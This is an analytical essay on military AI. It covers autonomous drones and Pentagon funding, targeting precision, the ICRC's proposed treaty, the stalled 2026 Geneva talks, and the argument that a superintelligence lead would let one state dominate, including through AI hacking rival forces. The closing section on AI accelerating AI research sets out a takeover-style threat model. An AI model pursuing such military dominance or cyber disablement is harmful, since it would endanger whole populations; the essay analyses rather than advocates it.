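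During the Vietnam War, American forces tried to win through faster targeting. They scattered sensors in the jungles of Laos and used computers to find North Vietnamese supply convoys. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) judges this expensive project mildly successful at best and notes that the enemy on the ground easily fooled it.

No war has been fought between similar sides where only one required human approval, so Lacey's main prediction is untested. Lacey concedes that systems that act without approval may collapse in situations outside their training data, and that soldiers would still have to hold the ground afterwards. The first concession is serious because a force that nobody can interrupt is the least able to recover from such a collapse. Even Scale AI, a company that promotes warfare by AI agents, wants a person permanently in or on the loop to handle cases that machines cannot.

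### Numbers

China could bring far more ships, missiles and troops to a war over Taiwan than the United States could quickly send there. In August 2023 Kathleen Hicks, then deputy defense secretary, announced the Replicator programme, which was meant to counter that advantage by fielding thousands of cheap drones within two years. Admiral Samuel Paparo, the American commander in the Pacific, told the Washington Post in 2024 that he wanted to turn the Taiwan Strait into an "unmanned hellscape", with drones holding up an invasion for a month while other forces arrived.

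The plan relies on exhausting the enemy's defences. A warship with 100 interceptors can destroy at most 100 drones if each interceptor stops one. If 150 drones attack, at least 50 get through, and the ship has no interceptors left for the missiles that follow. At $50,000 each, the drones cost $7.5 million, a tiny fraction of the price of the ship. Autonomy makes such an attack practical, because otherwise it would need 150 pilots and 150 radio links that the enemy could jam. According to Lacey, American military researchers have found that one person can control 110 drones 97 percent of the time.

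Replicator stalled without steady funding or a permanent home, and the Pentagon folded it into a new Defense Autonomous Warfare Group in late 2025, according to Defense One (2026). The group received $225.9 million for 2026, and the Pentagon has requested $53.6 billion for 2027. The increase is smaller than it looks because the 2027 figure covers all of the Pentagon's work on unmanned systems, including training and maintenance, as Task & Purpose explains.

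According to Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says*, only $16.9 billion of the Pentagon's request would buy unmanned systems. Another $14.4 billion would go to defences against enemy drones, $13.5 billion to supplying forces under attack, $4.5 billion to software that lets machines work together, and $4.3 billion to staff and organisation.

According to Breaking Defense (2026), most of the money depends on a reconciliation bill, a special budget measure that the Senate can pass by a simple majority. *'A terrible risk'* (Novelly, 2026) reported that senators who control military spending were already doubtful in June. Two days later, *Pentagon may 'sacrifice' traditional weapons to buy more drones if reconciliation fails* (Freedberg, 2026) quoted Michael on his fallback, which was to give up some expensive weapons for cheap autonomous ones. In October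 Hegseth was still asking for about $50 billion through reconciliation, though it is unclear how much of that overlaps with the budget request.

Hegseth expects the military to handle hundreds of thousands of one-way attack drones this year and millions later. The firmest plan so far is a $1 billion programme to supply about 340,000 small drones over two years. If President Zelensky's production figure is right, Ukraine builds that many in 12 days.

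Those drones would cost about $3,000 each, and drones at that price generally have a short range. The Taiwan Strait is about 130 kilometres wide at its narrowest point, and the American bases in the region are hundreds of kilometres further away. The United States would have to store such drones on Taiwan before a war, carry them there under fire or buy more expensive models. China is also the world's largest maker of small drones, so it would probably win a long production race. The case for relying on large numbers of drones is strongest for a defender who only has to sink troopships in a narrow stretch of water during the first weeks.

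### Deterrence

Nuclear weapons deter by threatening punishment, but a conventional force can also deter by convincing an attacker that the attack will fail. If Chinese leaders believed that drones would sink most of an invasion fleet, they would have good reason not to send it. Hill and Gerras extend the argument to diplomacy. They want limits on empowered military AI, but they think rivals will negotiate seriously only with a country that already has such AI.

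This kind of deterrence depends on what the rival believes, and it is hard to show a rival what software can do. Satellite images can show how many ships are in a harbour, but not whether the drones in a warehouse can coordinate an attack. If American officers demonstrated exactly how a swarm picks its targets, Chinese engineers could start designing decoys. Paparo said only that the capabilities were classified, which protects them but makes them less convincing.

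The war with Iran publicly demonstrated fast targeting, but it also revealed a weakness. In its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*, the Senate Appropriations Committee praises the performance of American forces in 2026 but warns that their operations exposed how thin the country's munitions stocks are. Faster targeting depletes those stocks sooner, since a force that strikes 340 targets a day uses at least 340 munitions a day unless one weapon can destroy several targets. The committee wants steady annual increases and doubts that one-time infusions of cash will be enough.

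Hill and Gerras also give a reason to doubt that deterrence would last. They expect fear of an American lead to drive Russia and China to build the same systems. Any American advantage would last only until those countries caught up, and the speed of these systems could become dangerous in a crisis.

### Precision

Soldiers sometimes kill civilians out of fear, exhaustion or anger. In a US Army survey of troops in Iraq in 2006, about a tenth admitted to mistreating civilians or damaging their property unnecessarily. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has long argued that machines could do better, because a robot does not need to protect itself. It can wait to see whether a man at a checkpoint is reaching for a gun, because if he is, the army loses only a robot.

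Bogosian, who served in an artillery unit, doubts that replacing soldiers would remove much moral judgement from war. An observer requests fire, a fire direction centre checks the coordinates and a gun crew shoots, without any one person weighing whether the killing is right. Bogosian also considers whether governments would start more wars if they had fewer soldiers to lose. In a simple model in which civilians make up half of the dead, robots raise total casualties only if governments count the difference between losing soldiers and losing comparable machines as more than a third of the total cost of war. Casualties could rise or fall, and Bogosian expects the result to be worse in foreign interventions than in wars of national defence.

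Hill and Gerras suggest that keeping a person in the loop could even make the outcome crueller. They cite research in which people who believed an algorithm had selected job applicants judged those applicants less capable of complex thought and emotion. Nobody seems to have tested whether the same happens with targets, but if it does, an officer may care less about the people on a machine's list than about those on an analyst's list.

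Precision can mean hitting the point aimed at or choosing the right target, and much of the published evidence concerns the first. Suppose an area contains 1,000 vehicles, 20 of them military, and the software classifies 95 percent of each kind correctly. It will flag 19 of the military vehicles and 49 of the 980 civilian ones, so almost three-quarters of the vehicles it flags will be civilian, however accurate the missiles are. A frightened soldier may do worse, but only a comparison under the same conditions would show this.

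No military has published such a comparison, and the evidence from Gaza and Somalia does not provide one. When the Pentagon announced Agent Network, it promised precision and less collateral risk but gave no numbers. INSS, a research institute at the National Defense University, warns of an "illusion of precision and control", in which operations look optimised while the system keeps reinforcing its own mistakes.

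The Pentagon has also weakened the offices that could collect the data. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered its weapons-testing office to cut its authorised civilian posts from 126 to 30, although staffing later partly recovered, according to Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*. The Pentagon counted 378 uses of AI in February 2026, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, a report by GAO, Congress's audit office. That month the office that oversees responsible use had filled only three of its ten posts (Oliverio (2026), *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*). The auditors also asked ten parts of the Pentagon about one AI project each. Four said that no requirements for their project matched the department's principles for responsible AI, and three were unsure whether anyone would continuously monitor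 their project's output (EconoTimes, *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026)). Such limited oversight is a poor basis for claims about precision, and it falls far short of the rigorous testing that Hill and Gerras ask for.

### Racing for the wrong thing

Some criticism of the strategy comes from inside the national security establishment. Robert Grossman, who runs a data science centre at the University of Chicago, and Emily Goldman, a cyber strategist at the National Security Agency, argue in *From Data to Victory* (2026) that militaries are in "the wrong race" when they rush to deploy the latest AI. They say militaries should aim for "analytic superiority", which means being better than the enemy at collecting data, building models from it and using those models, while making it harder for the enemy to do the same.

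One example is from the Second World War. Radar told the British where German bombers were, but controllers still had to work out where fighters could meet them. A simple geometric rule, the "Tizzy angle", saved several minutes and raised the interception rate to about 90 percent when the bombers' altitude was known. Ukraine's drones are a similar example. They follow a target through jamming with a technique from the 1970s, and Ukraine gained its advantage by putting that technique on cheap drones.

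Grossman and Goldman divide the work into four parts: building computing infrastructure, building models, deploying them, and an analytic strategy for choosing which problems deserve the effort. In their view, Hegseth's memo covers the first two. It encourages experiments but offers no reliable way to turn them into working systems, and it has no analytic strategy. They imagine an opponent that puts small, "good enough" models on ordinary mobile phones, links the phones together and overwhelms a force that has better models in the first 24 hours of a war.

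The criticism is partly unfair, because the memo does order data catalogues and measures of how AI affects missions. Grossman and Goldman count faster data and faster updates among the ways to win, so they don't object to speed itself. Their complaint about priorities is stronger, because a rule that units must have every new model within 30 days guarantees constant change without settling whether to spend the next year on finding mobile launchers or on keeping ships supplied.

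They are less convincing when they play down the importance of the most capable models. They point out that small specialised models found some of the software flaws that Anthropic's Mythos model discovered in spring 2026. But a defender who finds only some of the flaws is exposed to an attacker who finds the rest. The better model could therefore decide the outcome in cyber operations, even though a less capable one may be enough for a drone to follow a truck.

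Lacey thinks that recorded exercises, tests and thousands of simulations have given the American military the data it needs to train AI for war. Grossman and Goldman disagree here too, and see a lack of good data as a fundamental limit, because nobody can rerun a war the way a programmer can run code to check it. Exercises provide plenty of data on how American units move, shoot and communicate, but much less on what a Chinese commander would do, because the opponents are usually Americans playing a part.

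## The case for a treaty on autonomous weapons, and the states that oppose one

Nearly a hundred governments want a treaty to limit the kind of automation that Hegseth has ordered the Pentagon to speed up. In November 2026 they tried to open negotiations in Geneva, but Russia and the United States stopped them. Both sides accept that the laws of war already apply to autonomous weapons, but they disagree about whether those laws are enough.

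### What the laws of war require

International humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war, places three main duties on anyone who plans an attack. Distinction means attacking only fighters and military objects. Proportionality rules out an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the expected military advantage. Precaution means doing everything feasible to check the target and spare civilians, and calling off an attack that turns out to be unlawful.

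Software can apply distinction fairly well to objects with an unmistakable shape or signal, such as a tank or a radar. People are harder to classify because their legal status depends on what they are doing. The law protects a soldier who is surrendering or too badly wounded to fight, but to a sensor that soldier may look much like one who is taking cover. The law also protects a farmer who carries a rifle against thieves.

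Proportionality is hard to judge in advance. Suppose a commander launches an autonomous drone at six in the morning to hunt rocket launchers for four hours over 50 square kilometres. Destroying a launcher on an empty road at ten past six would be lawful, but it might not be at nine, when the same launcher is parked beside a crowded market. A pilot would see the market, but the drone's commander has to make one judgement at launch that covers every place and moment in which it might strike. That judgement becomes less reliable the longer the drone flies and the larger the area it searches. Programmers could set the drone to hold fire when it detects more than a certain number of people nearby, but the right number depends on how much the launcher matters that morning, which the drone cannot determine.

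Artillery crews face a milder version of this problem, since a street can fill up while a shell is in the air, but the delay is a minute rather than four hours. The ICRC accepts that existing law restricts autonomous weapons and already bans some of them, such as those that are indiscriminate by nature. It does not think the law resolves all the humanitarian and legal questions they raise.

### Who answers for a mistake

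If a soldier deliberately shoots a civilian, a court can try the soldier and any officer who gave the order. The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in 2007 that autonomous weapons could leave nobody to put on trial. Suppose an autonomous drone mistakes a wedding convoy for a military one and attacks it. The commander had good reason to expect the drone to work, the programmers had warned the army that it sometimes made errors, and punishing the machine would be pointless. Most war crimes require intent or knowledge, so a court might acquit everyone involved.

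Opponents of a treaty reply that the state remains responsible for what its forces do with any weapon, and that a commander who knowingly launches an unreliable drone can still face trial. Both points are correct, but state responsibility usually means compensation at best, and it is difficult to prove what a commander knew about the software. Accountability is already poor when people make the decisions, as the Pentagon's silence about the school in Minab shows. Autonomy would worsen this problem by removing the person who makes the last decision. A treaty could help by requiring armies to name a person responsible for each launch and record what that person knew.

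### The objection to machines that kill

Some critics would object even to a machine that made fewer mistakes than soldiers. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, has called autonomous weapons "morally repugnant". JURIST's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026) quotes an ICRC expert who said weapons aimed at people reduce human life to "data, algorithm, sensor and machine operations". On this view, whoever takes a life should at least be able to see the victim as a human being and decide not to shoot, as soldiers sometimes do but a weapon following a target profile never can.

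The argument does not easily account for weapons that armies already use. A shell cannot recognise the people it kills, and Bogosian's gun crews fire at coordinates. If a machine killed half as many civilians as human soldiers do, insisting on a human decision would mean more civilian deaths for the sake of a principle. It is also hard to explain why a machine should be allowed to target a tank with three people inside but not the soldier walking beside it. The argument is most persuasive when software picks out individual people, as it would if an army let a system like Lavender control a weapon. The argument does not depend on error rates, but people who reject it should want to see how machines' error rates compare with soldiers', and no army has yet published that comparison.

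### The Red Cross proposal

The ICRC first recommended new rules in May 2021, and most supporters of a treaty now want something close to its plan, which would ban two kinds of autonomous weapon and regulate the rest. The current version (ICRC, 2026) would ban unpredictable weapons, those whose workings and effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict or explain. An example would be a drone that kept learning after launch and added new kinds of target to its list. The plan would also ban anti-personnel autonomous weapons, those designed or used to target humans directly.

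All other autonomous weapons would face limits on their targets, how long and how widely they operate, and how many strikes they carry out. Armies could use them only where no civilians or civilian objects are present. A person would have to supervise them and be able to step in and switch them off in time, and some would have to destroy or disable themselves.

In August the ICRC (2026) asked for a rule that autonomous weapons attack only "military objectives by nature", such as tanks and radars. A bridge or a school can become a lawful target because of how the enemy uses it, but recognising this requires judging the situation as well as the object's shape, so the ICRC would leave such targets to people.

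The proposal would probably treat the weapons and software in current use, and some possible successors, as follows.

| System | Probable treatment |
|---|---|
| Drone that steers itself to a truck the pilot has marked | Not covered, because a person chose the target |
| Maven | Not covered as long as officers really decide |
| Phalanx | Allowed at sea, where it shoots at missiles and its operator can stop it |
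| Harpy | Allowed against radars, but only for a limited time, in a limited area and away from civilians |
| Drone that searches for soldiers on foot | Banned as anti-personnel |
| Drone that learns new kinds of target after launch | Banned as unpredictable |

Such a treaty would restrict armies less than its opponents often suggest, because Ukraine's higher hit rates come from guidance that the proposal would allow. But the restrictions would still matter. Small drones in Ukraine often hunt soldiers one at a time, and an army short of pilots would gain a lot from drones that could do this on their own. Read strictly, the rule about civilians would also keep autonomous weapons out of every inhabited town, including weapons used to defend the town against drones.

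### The case against a treaty

Governments that oppose a treaty have long argued that humanitarian law already applies to any weapon, so new weapons don't require new rules. States that belong to the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions must already check whether a new weapon would be lawful, and the United States, which does not belong, carries out similar reviews. A new ban might also block weapons that turn out to spare civilians. But general rules leave much to the attacker's judgment. Each army decides for itself what was "feasible" or "excessive", and armies rarely publish their weapons reviews. States have also added specific rules to general ones before. In 1995, governments agreed to ban lasers designed to blind people, although the law had long prohibited weapons that cause unnecessary suffering.

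Definitions are a more practical difficulty, because almost every word affects which weapons a treaty would cover. The draft *Rolling text* (2025) from the GGE on LAWS, the group of government experts that discusses these weapons in Geneva, provisionally describes a lethal autonomous weapon as "a functionally integrated combination" of weapons and technology that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention. If "lethal" is part of the definition, a state can argue that a drone built to destroy radars falls outside it. If a weapon has to "identify" its target, a simple mine probably does not count. "Functionally integrated" might cover a program in a headquarters that directs drones elsewhere, the arrangement that worries Bondar and Mande.

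In 2018 China said it supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but its proposed definition covered only weapons that nobody could stop once they had started, that killed indiscriminately and that could learn to exceed human expectations. Few generals would want such a weapon, so China would give up almost nothing by accepting a ban based on that definition.

Unsettled definitions are still a weak reason to refuse negotiations, since negotiators usually settle them during the talks. Negotiators for the 2008 treaty on cluster munitions (bombs and shells that scatter smaller bombs) had to decide which weapons counted. They exempted weapons with fewer than ten submunitions if each submunition met several conditions, such as being able to detect and attack a single target.

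Verification is the hardest problem. An inspector can count missile silos, but two drones that look identical may differ only in a setting that determines whether they wait for a pilot's approval, and an army can change that setting after the inspection. Sometimes, as with Anduril's Altius, it would only need to change its orders, not the software. Investigators can sometimes learn more from the wreckage after an attack. The drones that hit Zaporizhzhia in July apparently had no antennas, so no pilot could have been steering them at the end. But if a drone has an antenna, investigators can't tell from that whether a pilot was in control. The treaty could require armies to keep tamper-resistant logs of each attack, though they would be reluctant to give them to an outsider during a war.

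If cheating is easy to hide, a government that obeys a treaty may face an enemy that does not, and how much this matters depends on what the treaty bans. A military that gave up all autonomous weapons could lose ships to missiles too fast for humans to react to. One that gave up only anti-personnel and unpredictable systems, as the ICRC proposes, would keep Phalanx, Harpy and guided drones, and would lose much less if an enemy cheated. The fear of cheating is therefore a strong argument against a general ban but a weaker one against the ICRC's plan, except for militaries that expect to fight large numbers of infantry.

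### Rules without a treaty

The United States prefers its own rules and non-binding international commitments to a treaty. Its main rule is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and rewrote in January 2023. The directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" and testing under realistic conditions against an enemy that adapts. A weapon must finish its attack within the time and area the commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or get further instructions from its operator. Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development begins and again before troops receive them. Some weapons are exempt from this review, including supervised systems that defend ships and bases against sudden attack, and the deputy secretary of defense can waive it in urgent cases.

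These requirements are more concrete than anything on testing in the Geneva drafts, and they apply to a military that builds the weapons. But they are easy to undo, because the directive is a policy and not a law. The Pentagon can rewrite it, and the board that Hegseth set up in January can waive such rules. The cuts to the weapons-testing office also make the promise of rigorous testing less credible.

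The United States tried to spread similar practices by launching the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023. More than 50 states have endorsed it, pledging to review the legality of military AI, have senior officials oversee the most consequential uses, train operators, test systems throughout their life cycles and build in ways to switch them off. The declaration covers decision-support software such as Maven, which a treaty on autonomous weapons would probably not cover. But it bans nothing, and neither Russia nor China has endorsed it.

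Summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) have drawn more governments but produced less agreement. About 60 states, including the United States and China, backed a short call to action at The Hague in 2023. A similar number endorsed a more detailed "blueprint for action" in Seoul in 2024, but China did not. In A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed a list of principles, and both the United States and China declined. None of these texts was binding. Governments that say they oppose only legal obligations have therefore begun to refuse voluntary ones too, which makes it harder to believe that a voluntary approach would achieve more than a treaty.

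### Thirteen years of talks

Diplomats have discussed autonomous weapons mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which restricts arms such as incendiary weapons and booby traps through separate protocols. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which summarises a Guardian report, says that the CCW has produced no new law regulating weapons in 30 years, which is fair except for a 2003 protocol on clearing up unexploded munitions.

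The parties to the CCW first discussed autonomous weapons in 2013. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, experts met informally in each of the next three years, and in 2016 the parties set up a formal group of governmental experts. By 2019 the group had agreed on eleven broad principles, including that humanitarian law applies. In 2023 the parties told the group to write "a set of elements of an instrument", but "without prejudging its nature", as the CCW High Contracting Parties' *Final report* (2025) records. The experts therefore worked on the text for three years without knowing whether it would become a treaty.

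Their text asked for "context-appropriate human judgment and control", and delegates argued at length over what this meant. Support for starting negotiations still grew. Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details* (2025) reports that 42 states declared in September 2025 that they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft. By August 2026, Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition of campaign groups, counted more than 70 such states.

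Guterres had wanted a binding treaty by the end of 2026. In March the expert group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, said the world would realistically miss that deadline (Al-Monitor, 2026). The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September, but only after the United States and Russia had weakened it. The ICRC (2026) had already complained that the draft lacked a ban on weapons that target people, which is the part of the ICRC's proposal with the clearest moral basis.

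### The Seventh Review Conference

The parties met in Geneva on 16 November to decide what should follow. Russia held up the first day with a dispute over the rights of observers, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). Most states that spoke wanted to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a treaty and wanted to finish within a year, a deadline that about a dozen states supported. Halfway through the week, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. This count is not directly comparable with the earlier counts of 42 and 70, because being open to a treaty is a weaker commitment than being ready to start on a particular text.

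In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, Løvold (2026) followed the wording from draft to draft. By Thursday evening, the main parts of the majority's proposal were in square brackets, which diplomats use to mark words they have not agreed on. Someone had proposed "consider and formulate" in place of "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" in place of "protocol". On Friday afternoon, a new draft proposed a "framework protocol", which hardly anyone in the room could explain.

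Supporters of a treaty then made a series of concessions through the night. They first accepted an instrument with both binding and non-binding parts. At about two in the morning they accepted a text that left open whether the result would be binding, though it still committed states to "negotiate" and mentioned "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions was gone. The conference ended shortly before five.

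Løvold's newsletter belongs to Lex International, which favours stronger rules, and its account of the closed sessions relies partly on what delegates said in the corridors. But the conference president, Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni, confirmed the most important change, telling reporters that some countries had objected to "negotiate" and that delegates had settled on "elaborate".

The final document gives the expert group 2027 and 2028 to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". According to JURIST, the group will then recommend either a binding protocol or a non-binding framework, and the parties will decide. The United States said during the conference that it preferred voluntary norms. Russia argued that existing law already covers the technology, and cited its 2024 paper calling for a balance between humanitarian concerns and national defence. Its head of delegation reportedly said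 that Moscow had given the delegation no instructions allowing it to agree to negotiate anything.

*Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) quotes the Swiss foreign ministry calling the result "a significant step forward". This is partly right, since the group now has to write an instrument and not just elements of one. Thöni also told AFP, in The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026), that the process should work out which weapons states can forbid and which they can regulate. But the agreed wording doesn't require the group to do that, because Russia had the reference to prohibitions removed. The ICRC (2026) regretted that the conference had not agreed on "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate".

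Russia and the United States can therefore each use their veto at least twice more, once when the group tries to agree on a text and again when the parties decide whether to make it binding. Supporters accepted these terms presumably because a single objection could have ended the conference with no mandate.

### Going around the veto

States have bypassed the consensus rule before. In May 1996 a CCW conference agreed only weak limits on landmines. That October Canada invited any willing government to join a total ban on anti-personnel mines, and 122 signed it in December 1997. Norway began a similar process for cluster munitions after the CCW failed to agree on negotiations in 2006, and states adopted a treaty banning them in 2008. Supporters of an autonomous weapons treaty can also use the UN General Assembly, which decides by vote. When Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on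 the Arms Trade Treaty in March 2013, its supporters took the text to the Assembly, which adopted it within days by 154 votes to 3.

| Route | Example | Who can block it | United States, Russia and China |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCW | Ban on blinding lasers, 1995 | Any party | All three joined |
| Conference of willing states | Landmines, 1997; cluster munitions, 2008 | Nobody outside the group | None joined |
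| General Assembly | Arms Trade Treaty, 2013 | A majority or a large minority, depending on the vote | China joined in 2020; the United States signed but never ratified; Russia stayed out |

The UN General Assembly has passed resolutions on autonomous weapons every year since 2023. Support grew from 156 states in November 2025, as Asia Times reported, to 163 in October 2026, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. But voting for a resolution commits a government to very little, and some of those 163 states would not sign a treaty that the big powers reject.

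The landmine treaty is the best test of whether a treaty on autonomous weapons can work. More than 50 countries once made anti-personnel mines, and about a dozen still do or keep the right to. Members have destroyed over 55 million stockpiled mines, and legal trade has almost stopped. Recorded casualties from mines and explosive remnants fell from about 9,000 in 1999 to roughly 3,500 in 2013. The United States never joined but hardly used such mines for decades. The treaty on cluster munitions also influenced non-members. Textron, the last American manufacturer of cluster munitions, stopped making them in 2016 and cited the political climate among its reasons.

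Much of this progress depended on peace among the countries concerned. Russia has laid vast numbers of mines in Ukraine, and annual casualties worldwide have risen to around 6,000. The United States sent Ukraine cluster munitions in 2023 and anti-personnel mines in 2024. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland all border Russia or its ally Belarus. They kept to the landmine treaty while they had little need for mines, but left it between December 2025 and February 2026, when they thought they might need them.

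Autonomous weapons would be harder to ban than mines. Most armies could replace mines with other weapons, but autonomy lets drones overcome jamming and the shortage of pilots, and it is becoming more valuable. Violations would also be harder to detect, because investigators may need months to establish whether a drone chose its own target, whereas a deminer who digs up a mine knows what it is. Some parts would get past any controls on them, as the Nvidia computers in Russian drones show.

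A treaty without the major powers would therefore do little for soldiers on the front in Ukraine or in a war over Taiwan, but it would have greater effects elsewhere. European arms companies would stop designing and exporting the banned types if their governments joined, which could keep the most reliable versions out of smaller wars. American commanders who fight alongside allies would have to consider what those allies may lawfully support. Banks and pension funds could use the treaty's definition to decide which companies to avoid, as they did with cluster munitions. An anti-personnel ban would probably have the best chance of influencing states that haven't joined, because the public can understand it without knowing how the software works.

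Supporters can wait before choosing between the Geneva talks and a separate treaty. The CCW group will work until the end of 2028, and states signed the landmine treaty only 14 months after Canada invited them to negotiate it. Starting separate talks in 2027 might put pressure on the group, but it would also give Russia and the United States an excuse to abandon it.

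## The claim that whoever holds superintelligence could overpower every military

A treaty on autonomous weapons would matter much less if one state could soon defeat all the others with weapons that nobody has designed yet. In "The Free World Must Prevail", a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that a country a few years ahead in superintelligence would completely dominate the rest, even nuclear powers. He concludes that the United States must build superintelligence well before China does.

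The argument has five premises, and each relies on the ones above it.

| | Premise | Evidence in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | AI does AI research and so speeds up its own progress | Good evidence that this has begun, none that it can continue without people |
| 2 | Faster progress turns a small lead into a large one | Rough measurements of today's leads; their growth is a projection |
| 3 | Superintelligence squeezes decades of military research into a few years | Conjecture |
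| 4 | Robot factories turn the designs into huge numbers of weapons | Conjecture |
| 5 | The leader disarms its rivals before they catch up | Conjecture |

If each premise had an 80 percent chance of being true given the ones above it, the chance that all of them are true would be about one in three. The claim itself could be more likely than that, because other routes could lead to the same result. For example, Aschenbrenner suggests that the first superintelligent systems might hack into rival armed forces and shut them down before anyone had built a new weapon. That route would not require premises 3 and 4.

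### The Gulf War comparison

Aschenbrenner's main historical example is the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and at least as many troops, tanks and guns as the American-led coalition. It also had plenty of time to dig in, and attackers normally need three to five times as many soldiers as a prepared defender. The ground war lasted 100 hours. The coalition had 292 dead and lost 31 tanks, while Iraq had 20,000 to 50,000 dead and lost more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner puts the coalition's technological lead at 20 to 30 years and credits the victory to guided munitions, early stealth aircraft, better sensors, and tank sights that worked at night and in dust storms.

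The 1991 Gulf War shows that a technological lead can be decisive without a revolutionary weapon, but technology was not the only reason the coalition won. The political scientist Stephen Biddle argued in 1996 that the coalition's skill also mattered, because Iraqi units prepared poor positions and often failed to post sentries. A better-trained army might have lost far fewer tanks to the same equipment. The coalition also had five months to move its forces into the region almost undisturbed, bombed Iraq for more than five weeks before the ground attack and, most importantly, faced an enemy without nuclear weapons.

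Aschenbrenner gives two reasons why democracies should hold the lead. The first is that a dictator with superintelligence could replace soldiers and police officers with obedient machines and so stay in power indefinitely. The second is that a long lead would leave time for safety. A country two years ahead can spend six months checking that its systems do what it intends and still be ahead, which it could not do with a lead of two months.

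### How much AI research AI already does

The first premise has much better evidence now than it had in 2024. Between August and October 2026, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks studying research at Anthropic. It examined internal performance data, staffing figures and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributes 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI.

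The estimate is rough. In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) notes that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when the analysis includes other companies' models. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check why METR gives AI so much of the credit.

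Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that doubling the overall pace of AI progress takes much more than doubling researchers' output. (Cotra works at METR but took no part in the study.) Models improve through more computing power and better software, and faster researchers mainly improve the software. If computing power keeps growing at its old rate, software must improve perhaps 2 to 3 times as fast for overall progress to double. Researchers also need chips to test their ideas. In a simple model that weights labour and experiments equally, the pace of software progress is proportional to √(L × C), where L is research labour and C is the computing power for experiments. If C stays the same, making software progress 2 to 3 times as fast takes 4 to 9 times as much labour. Cotra raises this to about 10 times because researchers use up the easiest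 ideas first.

Anthropic's staff report a gain of about 12 times, but people are poor judges of such gains. In a METR trial in 2025, programmers thought AI had made them 20 percent faster, but it had slowed them by 19 percent. The result also depends heavily on the model. If labour had three times the weight of experiments, 2.5 to 4.3 times as much labour would be enough.

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and people still supervised the work. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the writer Benjamin Todd's extrapolation of the company's data, in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and plausibly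 does nearly all of it by the end of that year.

Weak judgement may limit how much AI can speed up AI research. When METR asked models to design new tests for AI, its staff found none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmark results with data from OpenAI and Google on their own use of AI. Extrapolations from METR's benchmark imply that models can reliably complete tasks 33 times as long as those they reliably complete inside OpenAI, and 41 times as long as those inside Google. AI could therefore write most of a laboratory's code while people still had to decide which experiments were worth running. Research would then speed up only until those people became the bottleneck.

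Many forecasters have nevertheless brought their dates forward. In August, a speed-up as large as METR's figures imply had less than a 4 percent chance under even the most aggressive model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, now expect that by some point in 2027 a company would rather have only AI systems doing its research than the world's best human researchers without AI. They give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will be able to do all white-collar work before 2028. Cotra's "naive extrapolation" puts superintelligence within a year. Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, presented similar forecasts to the military readers of Defense One.

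Others expect a longer wait. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) introduces a debate between Daniel Kokotajlo, one of Lifland's co-authors, and the AI researcher Ege Erdil. Kokotajlo puts the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 above 50 percent. Erdil puts it at about 20 percent, and his median date for full automation is 2040. Many of the forecasters who recently moved to earlier dates were reacting to the same METR study, so the shift is weaker evidence than their number suggests.

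### Turning months into multiples

Even if AI research speeds up, the second premise requires that the leader gains more from this than its rivals do. METR's "time horizon" can be used to estimate roughly how much advantage a lead gives. It measures how long skilled people need for tasks that a model completes half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found that the time horizon doubles about every 3.6 months and that the best public models reach up to 27 hours. In January, METR (2026) had put the doubling time since 2023 at 131 days, or about 4.3 months.

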